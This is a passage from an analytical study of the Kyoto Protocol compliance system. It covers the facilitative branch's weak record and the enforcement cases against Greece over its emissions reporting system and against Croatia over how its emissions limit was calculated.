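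The branch's reading of review reports became more systematic in 2019. Gao Xiang, one of its members, built an analysis spreadsheet that the other members named the "general analysis and overview" tool, or GAO. UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2019) describes a plan for four working groups to use it to look for problems in the reports that were persistent, significant or common to several countries. The branch could then discuss a problem internally, check whether the next review mentioned it, talk to the reviewers, or offer the country help.

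By 2023 there were three working groups. That September the branch considered their findings on ten reports, covering countries from Monaco to Japan, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2023). It considered 27 more in July 2024 and the last 13 in September 2025, for a total of 50 in three meetings. Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 meeting report mentions the branch approaching any country. The work was also running late. The last batch included reviews of inventories that Austria, Denmark, Finland and others had submitted in 2022. By the time the branch discussed them, the second commitment period and the extra time for fulfilling its commitments had both ended.

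The main product was a compendium of best practices and lessons learned, which the secretariat issued in August 2023 to update the 2017 account. According to UNFCCC's agenda for the September 2025 meeting, it brings together the branch's findings on how to identify persistent or significant problems. The branch asked its chair and vice-chair to share the compendium with other climate bodies, including the compliance committee of the 2015 Paris Agreement. That committee later agreed to meet online with members of the branch to hear how they had analysed the reports, according to UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025). The Paris committee faces a similar task with the reports countries submit under that agreement, so it may use the branch's methods more than they were used under Kyoto.

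The branch held its 28th meeting on 10 September 2025. The next day the plenary decided to schedule no more Committee meetings unless the bureau saw a need, and it recommended that governments consider the Committee's future. UNFCCC's *Informe anual del Comité de Cumplimiento a la Conferencia de las Partes* (2025) put this recommendation to the meeting of the Parties. Some governments seem to have lost interest already. In the same report, the Committee counted eleven posts across the two branches whose holders were staying on only because nobody had elected a successor, and three more that were vacant.

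### Why the branch did so little

The most important reason was how subjects were divided between the branches. Review teams spent most of their effort on inventories, national systems and unit accounts, and questions about those went to the enforcement branch. Late national communications fell to the facilitative branch, but a review team can't review a report that has not arrived. The branch therefore learned of the delays from the secretariat, and that information did not open a case.

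Until the end of 2007, the branch could get around this by giving early warning about national systems and inventories. It met only five times before that power lapsed. The draft decision to proceed with the 2006 complaint relied on the power, and when the vote failed, the branch lost what turned out to be its best opportunity to use it. Most of the enforcement branch's later cases also concerned national systems and inventories. An adviser who could have contacted a government when reviewers first found a weakness, before it became a formal question, might have prevented some of them.

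The high three-fourths voting threshold explains less of the branch's record than it appears to, because both of the main votes in 2006 were ties and a simple majority rule would not have settled them either. The branch lacked a tie-breaker, such as a rule that a complaint goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it. UNFCCC's 2017 review mentions no failed vote after 2006, but it does mention meetings without a quorum. From 2016 the branch met only once a year, according to UNFCCC's list of its meetings, and that probably held back its later work more than the voting rule did.

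The Committee was also short of money. Its supplementary budget for 2006–07 called for $697,160 in voluntary contributions, but governments had paid only $50,000 by September 2006. The money was for meetings, travel and staff, and none of it was meant for countries in difficulty.

The branch may have been inactive partly because its help wasn't needed. Italy, Austria and Croatia turned out to be on track, and most late reports eventually arrived. But national systems also had many problems that the branch had little power to address, so a lack of need can't fully explain its inactivity.

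Governments were also reluctant to ask for help, though less so when they faced a penalty. Monaco faced none for a late national communication, and it could easily decline an offer of advice from a branch without funds. Several countries already before the enforcement branch asked it to send their cases to the facilitative branch when they were about to lose their trading rights.

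## Greece, 2007–2008: a failure to maintain the emissions reporting system

The enforcement branch's first case, in early 2008, concerned Greece. Greece had a national system for estimating its emissions, but the contract for running it ran out before the government had decided who would take over the work.

From 2003 the National Observatory of Athens compiled the greenhouse gas inventory for the Ministry for the Environment, which approved it and sent it to the UN. In the government's presentation to the branch, *Hellenic Climate Change Policy/Implementation*, Politi (2008) explained that the ministry had also paid the observatory to design the national system, train ministry staff and hand over its methods and archives, so that the ministry could then continue the work itself.

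An expert review team visited Athens from 23 to 28 April 2007 to check Greece's initial report, the document in which each country calculated its assigned amount and described its national system. Filliger (2008), a Swiss member of the team, recounted in *National System Greece* that Greek officials told the reviewers on the first day that the observatory's mandate had ended and that nobody had decided how to proceed. The next day the reviewers asked how the work would continue, how the observatory's knowledge would reach its successor, and whether they could meet the new staff that week.

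The ministry replied on the last day of the visit that its own air pollution division now had technical responsibility. It did not name the staff who would do the work or describe their training, and the reviewers never met them. Greece sent organisation charts in June and a more general statement in November. The inventory due on 15 April 2007 arrived on 23 November, more than seven months late.

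Greece also missed a deadline that affected its emissions limit. Under the European Union's division of its joint target, Greece could emit 25 percent more than in its base year, so an overestimate of base-year emissions would have set that limit too high. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007), the reviewers found overestimates in the energy figures and asked for revised ones. Greece sent none, so the reviewers calculated six corrections themselves. The ministry did not say by the deadline whether it accepted them, which counted as acceptance under the rules. Greece's limit, known as its assigned amount, fell from 694.1 million to 668.7 million tonnes.

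The reviewers raised a question of implementation about Greece's national system, not about those corrections. They questioned whether Greece was maintaining its institutions and procedures, whether the staff were competent, and whether the system could deliver on time.

### The course of the case

The branch used the expedited procedure and reached a final decision in a little over fifteen weeks.

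| Date | Proceedings | Repairs in Greece |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2007 | The Committee receives the question | |
| 7 January 2008 | The bureau allocates it to the enforcement branch | |
| 22 January | The branch decides to proceed, by nine votes to none | |
| February | The branch invites four experts; Greece files its first submission | A new contractor, the National Technical University of Athens, starts work |
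| 4–5 March | Hearing in Bonn | |
| 6 March | Preliminary finding of noncompliance, by consensus | |
| 20–21 March | | The observatory completes the handover at a two-day meeting |
| 7–14 April | | Greece submits its 2008 inventory on time |
| 17 April | Final decision, by eight votes to one; the suspension begins | |
| 21 April | | A ministerial circular fixes roles and procedures |
| 16 July | Greece submits its plan | |
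| 8–13 September | A new review team visits Athens | |
| 7 October | The branch sends the plan back | |
| 27 October | Greece submits a revised plan and asks for reinstatement | |
| 13 November | The branch restores eligibility, by consensus | |

By the time of the hearing, Greece had changed its arrangements twice in about a year. The ministry had taken over technical work from the observatory in the first half of 2007, then contracted part of it to the university. The branch thought the second change raised the same concerns as the first.

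### Greece's defence

The government mainly argued that the reviewers had come at a bad time. The *Written Submission of Greece* (Ministry for the Environment, 2008) describes a reorganisation that began in early 2007 to give the ministry a larger role in the inventory. By February 2008 the ministry had formed a five-person climate team and assigned the technical work to the university. It was also making written agreements with the ministries and agencies that supplied data. The deputy environment minister attended the hearing to show that the government took the matter seriously.

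After the preliminary finding, Greece (2008) made a more combative case and asked the branch to drop the question. It argued that the new inventory proved the system worked, and that coordination within the European Union would keep future inventories complete and on time. It also complained that reviewers had treated other countries more gently, including some that had too few staff or had not finished their legal arrangements. According to Greece, the teams reviewing those countries had accepted late improvements, sometimes on the evidence of draft regulations alone, and had raised no question of implementation.

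The argument about European coordination was weak, because Greece had been part of the same EU system when its 2007 inventory arrived seven months late. The complaint about unequal treatment was stronger. Members of the branch had asked at the hearing whether different review teams applied the same standards, and Greece reported that the secretariat could not assure them that they did. At the April meeting where it decided against Greece, the branch referred the consistency of reviews to the Committee's plenary. In October, according to the UNFCCC's annual report on the Committee, the plenary said it was concerned about inconsistency and a shortage of reviewers.

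But even if other review teams had been too lenient, that would have been a reason to look harder at those countries, not evidence that Greece had a working system. By Greece's own account, the other countries had given their reviewers some evidence of improvement to assess. Greece did not describe its new arrangements in detail until two months after the review report came out.

### The experts and the demand for a visit

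The branch invited four experts on national systems: Filliger, Teemu Oinonen of Finland, William Kojo Agyemang-Bonsu of Ghana and Tatiana Tugui of Moldova. Filliger and Oinonen had been on the team that visited Athens. The branch asked them what a national system had to contain, what was wrong with the Greek one, whether reviewers applied the same methods elsewhere, and what Greece would have to do to resolve the question.

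Filliger thought the February submission was very good and answered most of the reviewers' questions, but he could not tell from a document whether the new team could do the job. He recommended another visit once that team had produced an inventory. Agyemang-Bonsu was more favourable and, as Greece quoted him, concluded that the system "should be able to produce a reliable inventory". Greece objected that the branch had ignored this opinion. In its finding, the branch reported and agreed with advice that it needed a new in-country review to assess compliance, but it did not set out what each expert had said.

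The two opinions are easier to reconcile than Greece suggested. Agyemang-Bonsu judged the system as Greece had presented it, while Filliger had reservations about whether the people in it could make it work. The reviewers had been trying to settle that question since April 2007.

Filliger listed what a visit should check, most importantly whether the emissions figures were consistent from year to year. Greece's limit was a percentage of its base-year emissions, so if the new team estimated recent years by a different method from the one the old team had used for the base year, the change of method could look like a rise or fall in emissions. Reviewers would also need to check whether the new team had received all the old team's information.

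In its final decision, the branch said that an on-time inventory "by itself does not demonstrate compliance" with the rules on national systems. It also wanted evidence of "whether and how the national system is maintained through transitions". The branch gave little explanation, but the distinction makes sense. The 2008 inventory showed that a contractor hired in February could deliver by April, but not what would happen when that contract ended. The original failure had occurred when an earlier contract ended.

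Greece replied that this condition was impossible to meet, because a visit could not take place soon and the rules required the branch to decide as soon as it had considered the April submission. The objection to the timetable was fair, since by then Greece could do almost nothing to prevent a suspension. But without one, Greece would have been allowed to trade on the basis of arrangements that no reviewer had examined. Greece had also caused much of the problem by not making its staff available in 2007. In November 2007 it had itself proposed that reviewers assess the new system together with the next inventory, which is essentially what the branch ordered.

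René Lefeber cast the only vote against the final decision. The decision names him but does not give his reason, and the branch did not agree on a way for members to explain dissenting votes until October 2008. He had voted to take up the case and had joined the consensus on the preliminary finding six weeks earlier. His objection may therefore have concerned Greece's April arguments or something in the final text, but this is a guess. He later joined the consensus to restore Greece's eligibility.

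### How Greece regained its eligibility

The final decision declared Greece in noncompliance, imposed the suspension, and required a plan showing how the reporting system would keep working through future transitions. The plan also had to include arrangements for a review visit.

Greece submitted its plan one day before the three-month deadline. The Ministry for the Environment's *Plan under Section XV of Annex to Decision 27/CMP.1* (2008) opens with a section meant to analyse the causes of noncompliance, but this section mostly retells the history of the case and again blames the fact that the visit coincided with the reorganisation. It does not explain why a contract that included training and a handover had ended with nobody ready to take over. Much of the rest describes the new system. The branch did not assess the document until October, almost twelve weeks after receiving it. It then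 concluded that the information was insufficient and asked for a revised plan that explicitly addressed each required element.

The case showed that the Committee's procedures had no rules on how a plan should be laid out or how quickly the branch should assess it. Later that week the plenary proposed the four-week target for assessing plans and a rule requiring a separate section for each element.

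By then the six new reviewers, none of whom had taken part in the 2007 visit, had already been to Athens. UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the greenhouse gas inventories of Greece* (2008) records that they met practically everyone who worked on the inventory. The ministry's climate team now had nine members, with alternates to cover for staff who left. The university had a team of six and a five-year contract that included training for the ministry's staff. The ministry kept the full archive in its own offices, so a future change of contractor need not interrupt access to the data. The reviewers confirmed that the observatory had completed its handover in March. They concluded that the system was fully operational and raised no question of implementation.

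They did find faults in the inventory that Greece had offered as proof in April. It left out some of the country's emissions, did not explain its methods fully, and used some data from 2005 onwards that did not match the data for earlier years. Greek officials said time had been short because the university's contract had begun only in February. Greece submitted corrected figures on 30 September, but they changed the total for 2006 by only 4,000 tonnes out of 133 million. The visit was therefore more useful as a test of the people and procedures than as a check on the total.

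The new figures also supported the 2007 reviewers' calculation. The university team put base-year emissions at 106.9 million tonnes, close to the reviewers' 107.0 million and well below Greece's original 111.1 million. The team had adopted some of the reviewers' recommendations, so the two estimates were not fully independent.

Greece attached the review report to its request for reinstatement, and the branch granted the request 17 days later. The enforcement branch's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008) relies mainly on the visit and mentions the revised plan in one paragraph, noting that it now addresses the required points. The visit mattered much more than the plan because Greece had made most of the repairs before the branch accepted any plan for them.

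### Incapacity, neglect or choice

There is some evidence that Greece lacked the capacity to maintain its reporting system. The ministry said that few experts in Greece had experience with the required methods, and it was considering help from another country for independent reviews. In April 2007 the ministry probably had no team that could produce an inventory.

But Greece could have avoided that position. It had employed a competent contractor for four years and had budgeted for training and a handover. When it needed a new contractor, it found a university team in Athens. Lialios (2008), in the *Kathimerini* newspaper article *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*, blamed the ministry for relying on an outside contractor, unlike other countries, and for doing nothing to keep the work going when the contract expired. Lialios also reported that the ministry had attacked critics such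 as WWF Greece, which first made the problem public. This account is harsher than Filliger's, which shows that Greece answered the reviewers, though without the details they wanted. But the unanswered corrections to the energy figures support Lialios's account.

Deliberate noncompliance is less likely. Greece had a possible motive to obscure its emissions, since in 2006 they were 24.5 percent above the base year, just under its limit of 25 percent. But at the hearing it volunteered a forecast that without further measures it would emit 152.4 million tonnes a year in 2008–2012, against an allowance of 133.7 million. A government trying to hide an excess would hardly have presented that figure to the enforcement branch. Nor did the reviewers accuse Greece of falsifying data. Neglect is the best explanation. The ministry had the means to keep the system running but failed to organise the succession,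 which left Greece temporarily unable to comply.

### What the enforcement case achieved

The branch set a condition for regaining trading rights, and Greece hired the people it needed to meet it. Greece ended up with a larger team, a training arrangement, a secure archive and a week of detailed advice from foreign specialists. The result looked much like assistance, but the branch did not pay for any of this or provide the training.

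The threat of suspension probably did more than the suspension itself, since the university was at work and the handover was complete before the final decision. For ten months reviewers had asked how the new system would work and received only general answers, but Greece sent a full description seven weeks after the case reached the enforcement branch. This is good evidence that the prospect of a penalty focused the ministry's attention, though some of the improvement was already under way. A 2007 ministerial decision had established the university's contract, so Greece might have repaired the system in 2008 without a case, but perhaps more slowly and with less attention to the next handover. The circular setting out procedures for future handovers is dated four days after the suspension.

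A letter from the facilitative branch probably would not have had the same effect. The question reached the Committee on the last day that branch could give early warning about national systems. With an earlier offer of help, Greece might have found a new contractor sooner. But the reviewers had already told the ministry what was missing, and the ministry had not supplied it.

### What the suspension cost

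Greece was ineligible for 210 days, from 17 April to 13 November 2008. Lialios mistakenly reported a three-month suspension, but three months was the deadline for submitting the plan. A senior European Commission official told the newspaper that neither the Greek state nor its companies could trade emission rights during the suspension. The restriction potentially affected 152 industrial firms in the EU's emissions trading system.

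The suspension probably had little direct effect. Lialios expected few serious problems because the Greek market was small and Greek businesses were wary of trading. The state-controlled Public Power Corporation, the country's largest emitter, belonged to three carbon funds but had not yet made any transactions. The government had no urgent need to buy units either. The commitment period had only just begun, and Politi told the branch that planned measures would cut emissions by 20.3 million tonnes a year, slightly more than the 18.7 million needed to meet the target. A suspension late in the period would have been more serious for a country that was short of units or had many to sell.

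Most of the pressure on Greece seems to have been political. Greece was the first country the branch found in noncompliance, and the EU's environment commissioner, who was Greek, was then urging China and the United States to cut their emissions. Lialios also expected the Commission to begin legal action, because the failure breached EU law as well.

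## Croatia, 2009–2012: a dispute over how its emissions limit was calculated

Croatia had a working reporting system, and the dispute was only about 3.5 million tonnes that the government added to its 1990 emissions before calculating its emissions limit for 2008–2012. Croatia relied on a decision that governments had adopted in 2006 under the UN climate convention. Expert reviewers thought the addition had no basis in the Kyoto Protocol, and in November 2009 the enforcement branch agreed. Croatia appealed, refused to submit the plan the branch had ordered, and accepted the lower figure only at the end of 2011.

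### Power stations outside Croatia

Until 1991 Croatia was part of Yugoslavia, which ran a single electricity system and built its coal-fired power stations near the mines, none of which were in Croatia. In its first submission to the branch, Croatia (2009) said that it had invested in power stations in Serbia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina and had drawn electricity from them under long-term contracts. It put the emissions from this electricity at about 4.2 million tonnes. Emissions within Croatia were 31.3 million tonnes in 1990.

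Greenhouse gas inventories count emissions in the country where they occur, so Croatia's accounts left out the emissions of these power stations, and its 1990 figure was low. If Croatia later replaced their electricity with power generated at home, its recorded emissions would rise even if Croatians used no more electricity. Other former communist countries had chosen an earlier base year, when their industries were still running at full capacity. An earlier year would not have helped Croatia, because the power stations were outside its territory then too.

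The disadvantage was real, though Croatia overstated it. Its own fossil-fuel plants supplied 27 percent of the electricity it used in 1990. UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) reproduces the main papers in the case. In one of them, the government attributes all the remaining electricity to plants elsewhere in Yugoslavia, but the government's own chart also shows hydropower.

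Croatia asked for special treatment in 2001. Governments agreed in principle in 2005 and settled the amount in Nairobi in November 2006. Their decision, 7/CP.12, allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions level for the purposes of Article 4, paragraph 2, of the climate convention. That paragraph contains the general duty of industrialised countries to limit their emissions. The decision does not mention the Kyoto Protocol.

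The European Union, at least, thought the omission mattered. According to UNFCCC's *Background information on the evidence from a Party* (2010), it stated in Nairobi that the decision did not affect the base year for Croatia's Kyoto limit. Croatia ratified the Protocol five months later and afterwards told the branch that it had made the decision a condition of ratifying.

### What the addition was worth

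Croatia's target was 95 percent of its base-year emissions in each of five years. Each tonne of base-year emissions would therefore add 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 tonnes to its assigned amount, and the addition of 3.5 million tonnes to the base year would add 3.5 × 4.75 = 16.625 million tonnes. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Croatia* (2009) gives both sides' figures.

| Tonnes | Croatia | Reviewers |
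|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 31,321,790 | 31,321,790 |
| Addition | 3,500,000 | 0 |
| Base-year level | 34,821,790 | 31,321,790 |
| Assigned amount (base-year level × 4.75) | 165,403,503 | 148,778,503 |
| Commitment period reserve (90 percent) | 148,863,153 | 133,900,653 |

The commitment period reserve was the safeguard against over-selling. The reviewers raised a separate question of implementation about it, but the answer depended entirely on the assigned amount. Croatia could sell only the units it held above the reserve, about 16.5 million by its own figures and 14.9 million by the reviewers'. The difference mattered little because Croatia expected to run short of units.

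The limit itself mattered more, because Croatia's emissions in 2007, 32.4 million tonnes, were above the reviewers' figure and below its own. The reviewers' figure allowed an average of 29.8 million tonnes a year, and Croatia's allowed 33.1 million. The government forecast that Croatia would exceed the lower limit by a total of 21 to 25 million tonnes over the five years. With the 30 percent surcharge, it would have to make up about 30 million tonnes, nearly as much as it emitted in a year.

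The same forecast weakens Croatia's claim that it needed only the addition to comply. Subtracting 16.6 million tonnes would still have left Croatia 4 to 8 million tonnes over its limit, and the government acknowledged that it would need further measures. The forecast also turned out to be too high, since the facilitative branch noted in 2014 that Croatia was on track to meet its commitment.

### Two treaties and two decision-making bodies

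The Committee received the review report on 27 August 2009, and the bureau sent the case to the enforcement branch the next day. The branch used the expedited procedure. It held a hearing in Bangkok on 11 October and adopted a preliminary finding of noncompliance by consensus two days later. Its meeting in Bonn in late November lacked a quorum, so the members finished voting electronically. They confirmed the finding on 26 November by nine votes to none, with one abstention.

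The branch started from the fact that the convention and the Protocol are separate treaties with separate assemblies, the Conference of the Parties (COP) and the meeting of the Parties. Although every country in the Protocol was also in the convention, the branch held that a COP decision applied under the Protocol only if the Protocol or a decision of its own meeting gave it that effect.

The branch then looked for such a provision in Article 3, which contains the emission limits. Paragraph 5 of that article allowed former communist countries to use a historical base year or period other than 1990. Governments had approved the choices of four of them, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania, in 1996 in decision 9/CP.2. Hungary, for example, used its average emissions in 1985–1987. Certain other countries could propose a different year for the meeting of the Parties to accept or reject. Paragraph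 6 allowed former communist countries some more flexibility, but only for commitments outside Article 3. The branch concluded that neither paragraph let a country keep 1990 as its base year and add tonnes to that year's emissions.

The enforcement branch declared Croatia in noncompliance with the rules for calculating the assigned amount, required a plan within three months, and barred it from the market mechanisms. The branch found that Croatia did "not yet" meet the conditions, so in practice the decision kept Croatia from entering the market, whereas Greece had lost a right it already held.

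The branch's reasoning is unclear on whether the meeting of the Parties could have allowed Croatia's addition. The branch acknowledged that the meeting had never considered Croatia's circumstances, and it twice suggested that Croatia raise them there. It also said that decision 7/CP.12 gave no basis for the addition "in the absence of" a decision by the meeting, which implies that such a decision would have been enough. But if Article 3 permits only a change of base year, an addition would seem to require an amendment, and the branch did not explain how a decision alone could have permitted it.

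### The argument from the treaty's purpose

Croatia replied that the branch had read the Protocol too narrowly. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider a treaty's object and purpose. Croatia argued that the Protocol existed to carry out the climate convention, so the branch should have read the two together and honoured an adjustment that governments had already found fair.

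Croatia said that the Vienna Convention favours purpose over grammar, but the Convention requires interpreters to give words their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. That purpose did not clearly favour Croatia either. The climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations. Decision 7/CP.12 left the historical emissions of Croatia's neighbours unchanged, so the addition would have increased the total that Kyoto countries could emit by 16.6 million tonnes.

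Croatia also relied on decision 9/CP.2, whose later paragraphs invited other former communist countries to ask for flexibility and mentioned a different base year only as an example. Decision 7/CP.12 cited 9/CP.2, and Article 3, paragraph 5, of the Protocol referred to it, so Croatia argued that paragraph 5 covered its own adjustment too. But paragraph 5 requires a country to use "that base year or period", and Croatia's base year was still 1990. Croatia's reading would also leave the restriction in paragraph 6 with very little effect, because a country could obtain any kind of flexibility on its emissions limit through paragraph 5.

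The government was more persuasive when it asked what decision 7/CP.12 was for if it did not apply to Kyoto. Under the convention, industrialised countries were asked only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, originally by 2000. By late 2006, an addition that counted only under the convention would have been of very little use, yet governments had spent five years on it. The branch answered that the decision had "ongoing relevance" for commitments under the convention, but it gave no example.

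The European Union's statement in Nairobi makes the result less surprising. Governments may have agreed on the number because they had left its effect on Kyoto open. In November 2009 Croatia argued that any Kyoto country with an objection would have raised it when governments adopted the decision, although the EU had done almost exactly that. Croatia later replied that this was an oral remark, made only after the EU had joined in the adoption. Croatia was right that one group's statement could not bind the others, but the secretariat places the statement earlier, when a preparatory body recommended the decision to the COP. Croatia therefore knew before it ratified that the largest bloc of countries with Kyoto limits disagreed with its reading.

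### Slovenia and Iceland

Croatia's best argument concerned Slovenia. In 1998, a year after governments adopted the Protocol, the COP allowed Slovenia to use a base year other than 1990. Slovenia chose 1986, and also used that year to calculate its Kyoto limit. According to Croatia, the meeting of the Parties never confirmed this, and the reviewers never questioned it.

Slovenia was not one of the four countries in decision 9/CP.2, so under the branch's reading of paragraph 5 it would have needed the acceptance of the meeting of the Parties. If Croatia's account is right, reviewers let one COP decision apply under the Protocol but not another.

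The branch replied that Slovenia's base year was not before it and that it had no mandate to decide whether reviewers treated countries equally. This was procedurally correct, because no review team had raised a question about Slovenia. Croatia was wrong to say that the branch had accepted Slovenia's position, since the branch had never ruled on it. But Croatia still had no way to have the comparison examined, and Greece had faced the same problem in 2008.

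The branch had a better answer in its preliminary finding, which noted that Slovenia had changed its base year rather than adding tonnes to it. The Protocol provides for a change of year, so the comparison with Slovenia weakens the argument about two separate bodies but not the argument that Article 3 allows only one kind of flexibility. Croatia answered that the form made no difference, since its addition raised its base by 11 percent and the other countries had gained 9 to 23 percent by changing years. That is a fair point about the size of the benefit. But a country that changes its base year uses emissions that occurred on its own territory and that reviewers can check, whereas governments negotiated the 3.5 million tonnes.

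Iceland's example was less useful to Croatia. A COP decision of 2001 let a very small country leave the carbon dioxide from certain large industrial projects out of its national total, up to an average of 1.6 million tonnes a year. Croatia pointed out that the meeting of the Parties had not confirmed this decision either. But governments wrote it specifically for the Protocol's first commitment period, before the Protocol was in force and before its own meeting existed. By November 2006 that meeting existed, and the Kyoto countries could have used it to adopt a matching decision for Croatia. Croatia also claimed, wrongly, that the 2001 decision let Iceland add 1.6 million tonnes to its base year emissions.

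Croatia said it had accepted its 5 percent target on the understanding that it would later get an adjustment. It also said that when it tried to use the rule on industrial projects, other governments told it to seek flexibility under the convention instead, so that the rule would apply only to Iceland. The only evidence for this bargain in the case file is Croatia's own account. If that account is accurate, it may explain why Croatia felt cheated. It had followed other governments' advice, then found that flexibility under the convention did not apply under the Protocol.

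### The complaints about procedure

After losing, Croatia accused an alternate member of the branch, Tuomas Kuokkanen, of a conflict of interest. Kuokkanen had been in Finland's delegation in Nairobi when the EU made its statement about Croatia, and Finland held the EU presidency at the time. Under the Committee's rules, members had to avoid "real or apparent conflicts of interest" and stay out of any matter in which they had one.

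Kuokkanen took part in the discussions that led to the decision to proceed and to the preliminary finding. He did not vote on either, because he was an alternate and the member he would have replaced voted. He was absent from the November meeting and did not vote on the final decision. Croatia described him as the person who had argued against it in Nairobi, but the secretariat's account shows only that he was on the delegation. He replied in March 2010 that he had not broken the rules.

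Kuokkanen at least appeared to have a conflict of interest, because the EU had taken a position on the exact question the branch had to decide. Members with a conflict had to stay out of the discussion as well as the vote. However, he is unlikely to have changed the result, since nine members supported the final decision after a meeting he did not attend. Croatia also raised its concern too late. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2010) notes that the facts were available to Croatia during the proceedings. The Committee's plenary later said that a country should raise such a concern no later than the hearing. It also agreed that serving on a delegation was not a conflict in itself, though it could become one in some circumstances.

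Croatia's other procedural complaint was about the EU statement. The rules required the branch to tell a country what information it had considered and to let the country comment in writing. The branch cited the record of the Nairobi discussion in a footnote to its final decision but not in the preliminary finding, so Croatia had no written notice of the record while it could still reply. This looks like a real but small lapse, because Croatia admitted that members had mentioned the statement at several meetings, and the branch's conclusion rested on the text of the Protocol.

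Croatia did not mention the choice of experts in its appeal, though it had some reason to object. All three experts the branch invited had served on the team whose conclusion was in dispute. They specialized in emissions inventories, while the disagreement was about treaty law.

### Whether Croatia had a right to appeal

Croatia appealed to the meeting of the Parties on 14 January 2010, one day before the 45-day limit expired. Decision 27/CMP.1 allowed a country to appeal only against a final decision of the enforcement branch "relating to Article 3, paragraph 1", and only if the country believed the branch had denied it due process. The meeting had to consider the appeal at its next session. It could override the branch's decision by a three-fourths majority, which would send the case back to the branch. The decision stood while the appeal was pending.

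The branch had found Croatia in breach of paragraphs 7 and 8, which govern how to calculate the assigned amount, and not of paragraph 1, which sets the emissions limit. UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011), a paper that governments requested because of this case, sets out two readings of the appeal rule. Under the narrow reading, a country could appeal only against a finding that it had exceeded its limit, and no such finding was likely before 2015, when the reviews for the last year of the period were due to finish. Under the broad reading, a country could also appeal against a decision that affected its ability to meet the limit, such as a suspension from trading.

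The broad reading would open the appeal to nearly every country that lost before the branch, and the UNFCCC paper accepts that the wording was meant to exclude some decisions. Croatia's better argument was that the branch had in effect fixed the country's assigned amount, and that no one can apply paragraph 1 without knowing that number. Greece's case, about staff and contracts, had a much weaker connection to the emissions limit.

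However, decision 27/CMP.1 lists emissions limits separately from reporting and eligibility in the branch's mandate, and the bureau had assigned Croatia's case to reporting and eligibility. The narrow reading probably fits the rules better. But "relating to" is vague, and the drafters could have prevented the dispute by naming the kind of finding they meant.

Even if the rule covered the case, it did not cover Croatia's arguments about the meaning of the treaties, which made up most of the appeal. The UNFCCC paper concludes that a country could not appeal against the substance of a decision. That leaves the complaints about Kuokkanen and the EU statement as grounds for appeal. Part of the argument about Slovenia might also have qualified, because the paper treats consistency in decision-making as an element of due process.

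The remedies Croatia wanted were also a problem. It asked the meeting either to confirm that the addition applied to its Kyoto limit or to send the case back to the branch with an instruction to drop it. The paper found that the meeting could set aside a decision but apparently could not tell the branch how to decide the case again, though the meeting could use its general powers to change the underlying rules. So the confirmation was a political decision that Croatia could have requested without an appeal, as the branch had suggested.

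The meeting of the Parties took up Croatia's appeal in Cancún in late 2010. It was the first appeal the meeting had received, and governments could not agree on how to handle it. They asked the secretariat for a paper and moved the item to the next year's agenda. Croatia withdrew the appeal before the paper came out, so the meeting never settled what its appeal rule meant.

### Withdrawal and reinstatement

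The plan the branch had ordered was due on 2 March 2010. When the secretariat asked about it, Croatia replied that it would not submit one because it had appealed. This was a clear breach, since the decision remained in force during the appeal. The branch had no further penalty to apply and asked the plenary to report the breach to the meeting of the Parties.

The Croatian government decided on 21 June 2011 to withdraw its appeal, and the secretariat received the minister's letter on 4 August. UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) reproduces the letter, which gives no reason, so any explanation is a guess. Croatia was negotiating to join the European Union at the time and may not have wanted to continue a dispute in which the EU had taken the other side. Its emissions outlook may also have improved.

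In November 2011 Croatia submitted a short plan in which it offered to withdraw its disagreement with the reviewers. The Compliance Committee's enforcement branch thought the plan was incomplete but the offer was a sufficient remedy. It proposed that Croatia ask the secretariat to record the reviewers' two figures and that the secretariat confirm it had done so. Croatia and the secretariat exchanged letters to this effect on 27 and 30 December, and the branch declared Croatia fully eligible on 8 February 2012.

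Croatia had been excluded from the market for 804 days, almost four times as long as Greece. The exclusion could have hurt a country that expected to need extra units, because it prevented purchases through the mechanisms, but it seems to have done Croatia little harm. Croatia's *True-up report*, its final accounting for the period, shows that the government's account held 148,778,503 assigned amount units at the start of 2014, exactly the reviewers' figure, and no units of any other kind. Croatia had apparently not needed to buy units even after it regained the right to do so.

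### Disagreement as a cause of noncompliance

Croatia had the capacity to comply. The reviewers who visited Zagreb in October 2008 praised its legal and institutional arrangements, and an experienced consultancy was compiling the inventory under a three-year contract. The reviewers recommended more staff and better methods, but found that the inventory system could perform its functions and made no corrections of their own to the figures.

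The government also disclosed the 3.5 million tonnes, cited the decision it relied on, and answered the reviewers' questions promptly. It accepted their technical advice even when this was to its disadvantage. During the review, it lowered its estimate of 1990 emissions by 1.2 million tonnes, which reduced its claim by 5.7 million tonnes of assigned amount. This revision suggests that the government was not seeking the largest possible allowance by any means.

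Croatia's noncompliance is best explained by a disagreement about what the rules required. Its argument about the emissions limit was plausible, it took that argument to the proper bodies, and it accepted the reviewers' figure without having won anything in return. Deliberate noncompliance is still hard to rule out entirely, because Croatia deliberately refused to submit a plan and had a strong interest in the reading it defended. A government can use a legal argument as cover for a choice it has already made. The Chayeses' remedy for disagreements about what rules require was to clarify the rules.

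No part of the Kyoto system had that task. The reviewers said they could make only a technical assessment. The facilitative branch could have advised Croatia to seek a decision from the meeting of the Parties, but it could not have ruled on the assigned amount. The enforcement branch had members with legal experience and did interpret the Protocol, but it could do so only while deciding whether a country was in noncompliance, and a country found in noncompliance faced fixed consequences. The meeting of the Parties could have changed the rule, but it met once a year and received the dispute as an appeal about procedure.

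The branch ruled almost two years into the commitment period. A ruling before Croatia ratified would have been far more useful, because Croatia could then have decided whether to join with a limit of 148.8 million tonnes, or pressed for a decision under the Protocol while it could still use its ratification as leverage.

Excluding Croatia from trading also went further than the dispute required. Buyers needed protection against the 16.6 million units that might not be valid, but no one doubted the other 148.8 million. The secretariat could have recorded the reviewers' figure provisionally and let Croatia trade on that basis until governments settled the question. This would have protected buyers just as well, though it would have given Croatia less reason to back down. The branch's fixed list of consequences did not include this option.

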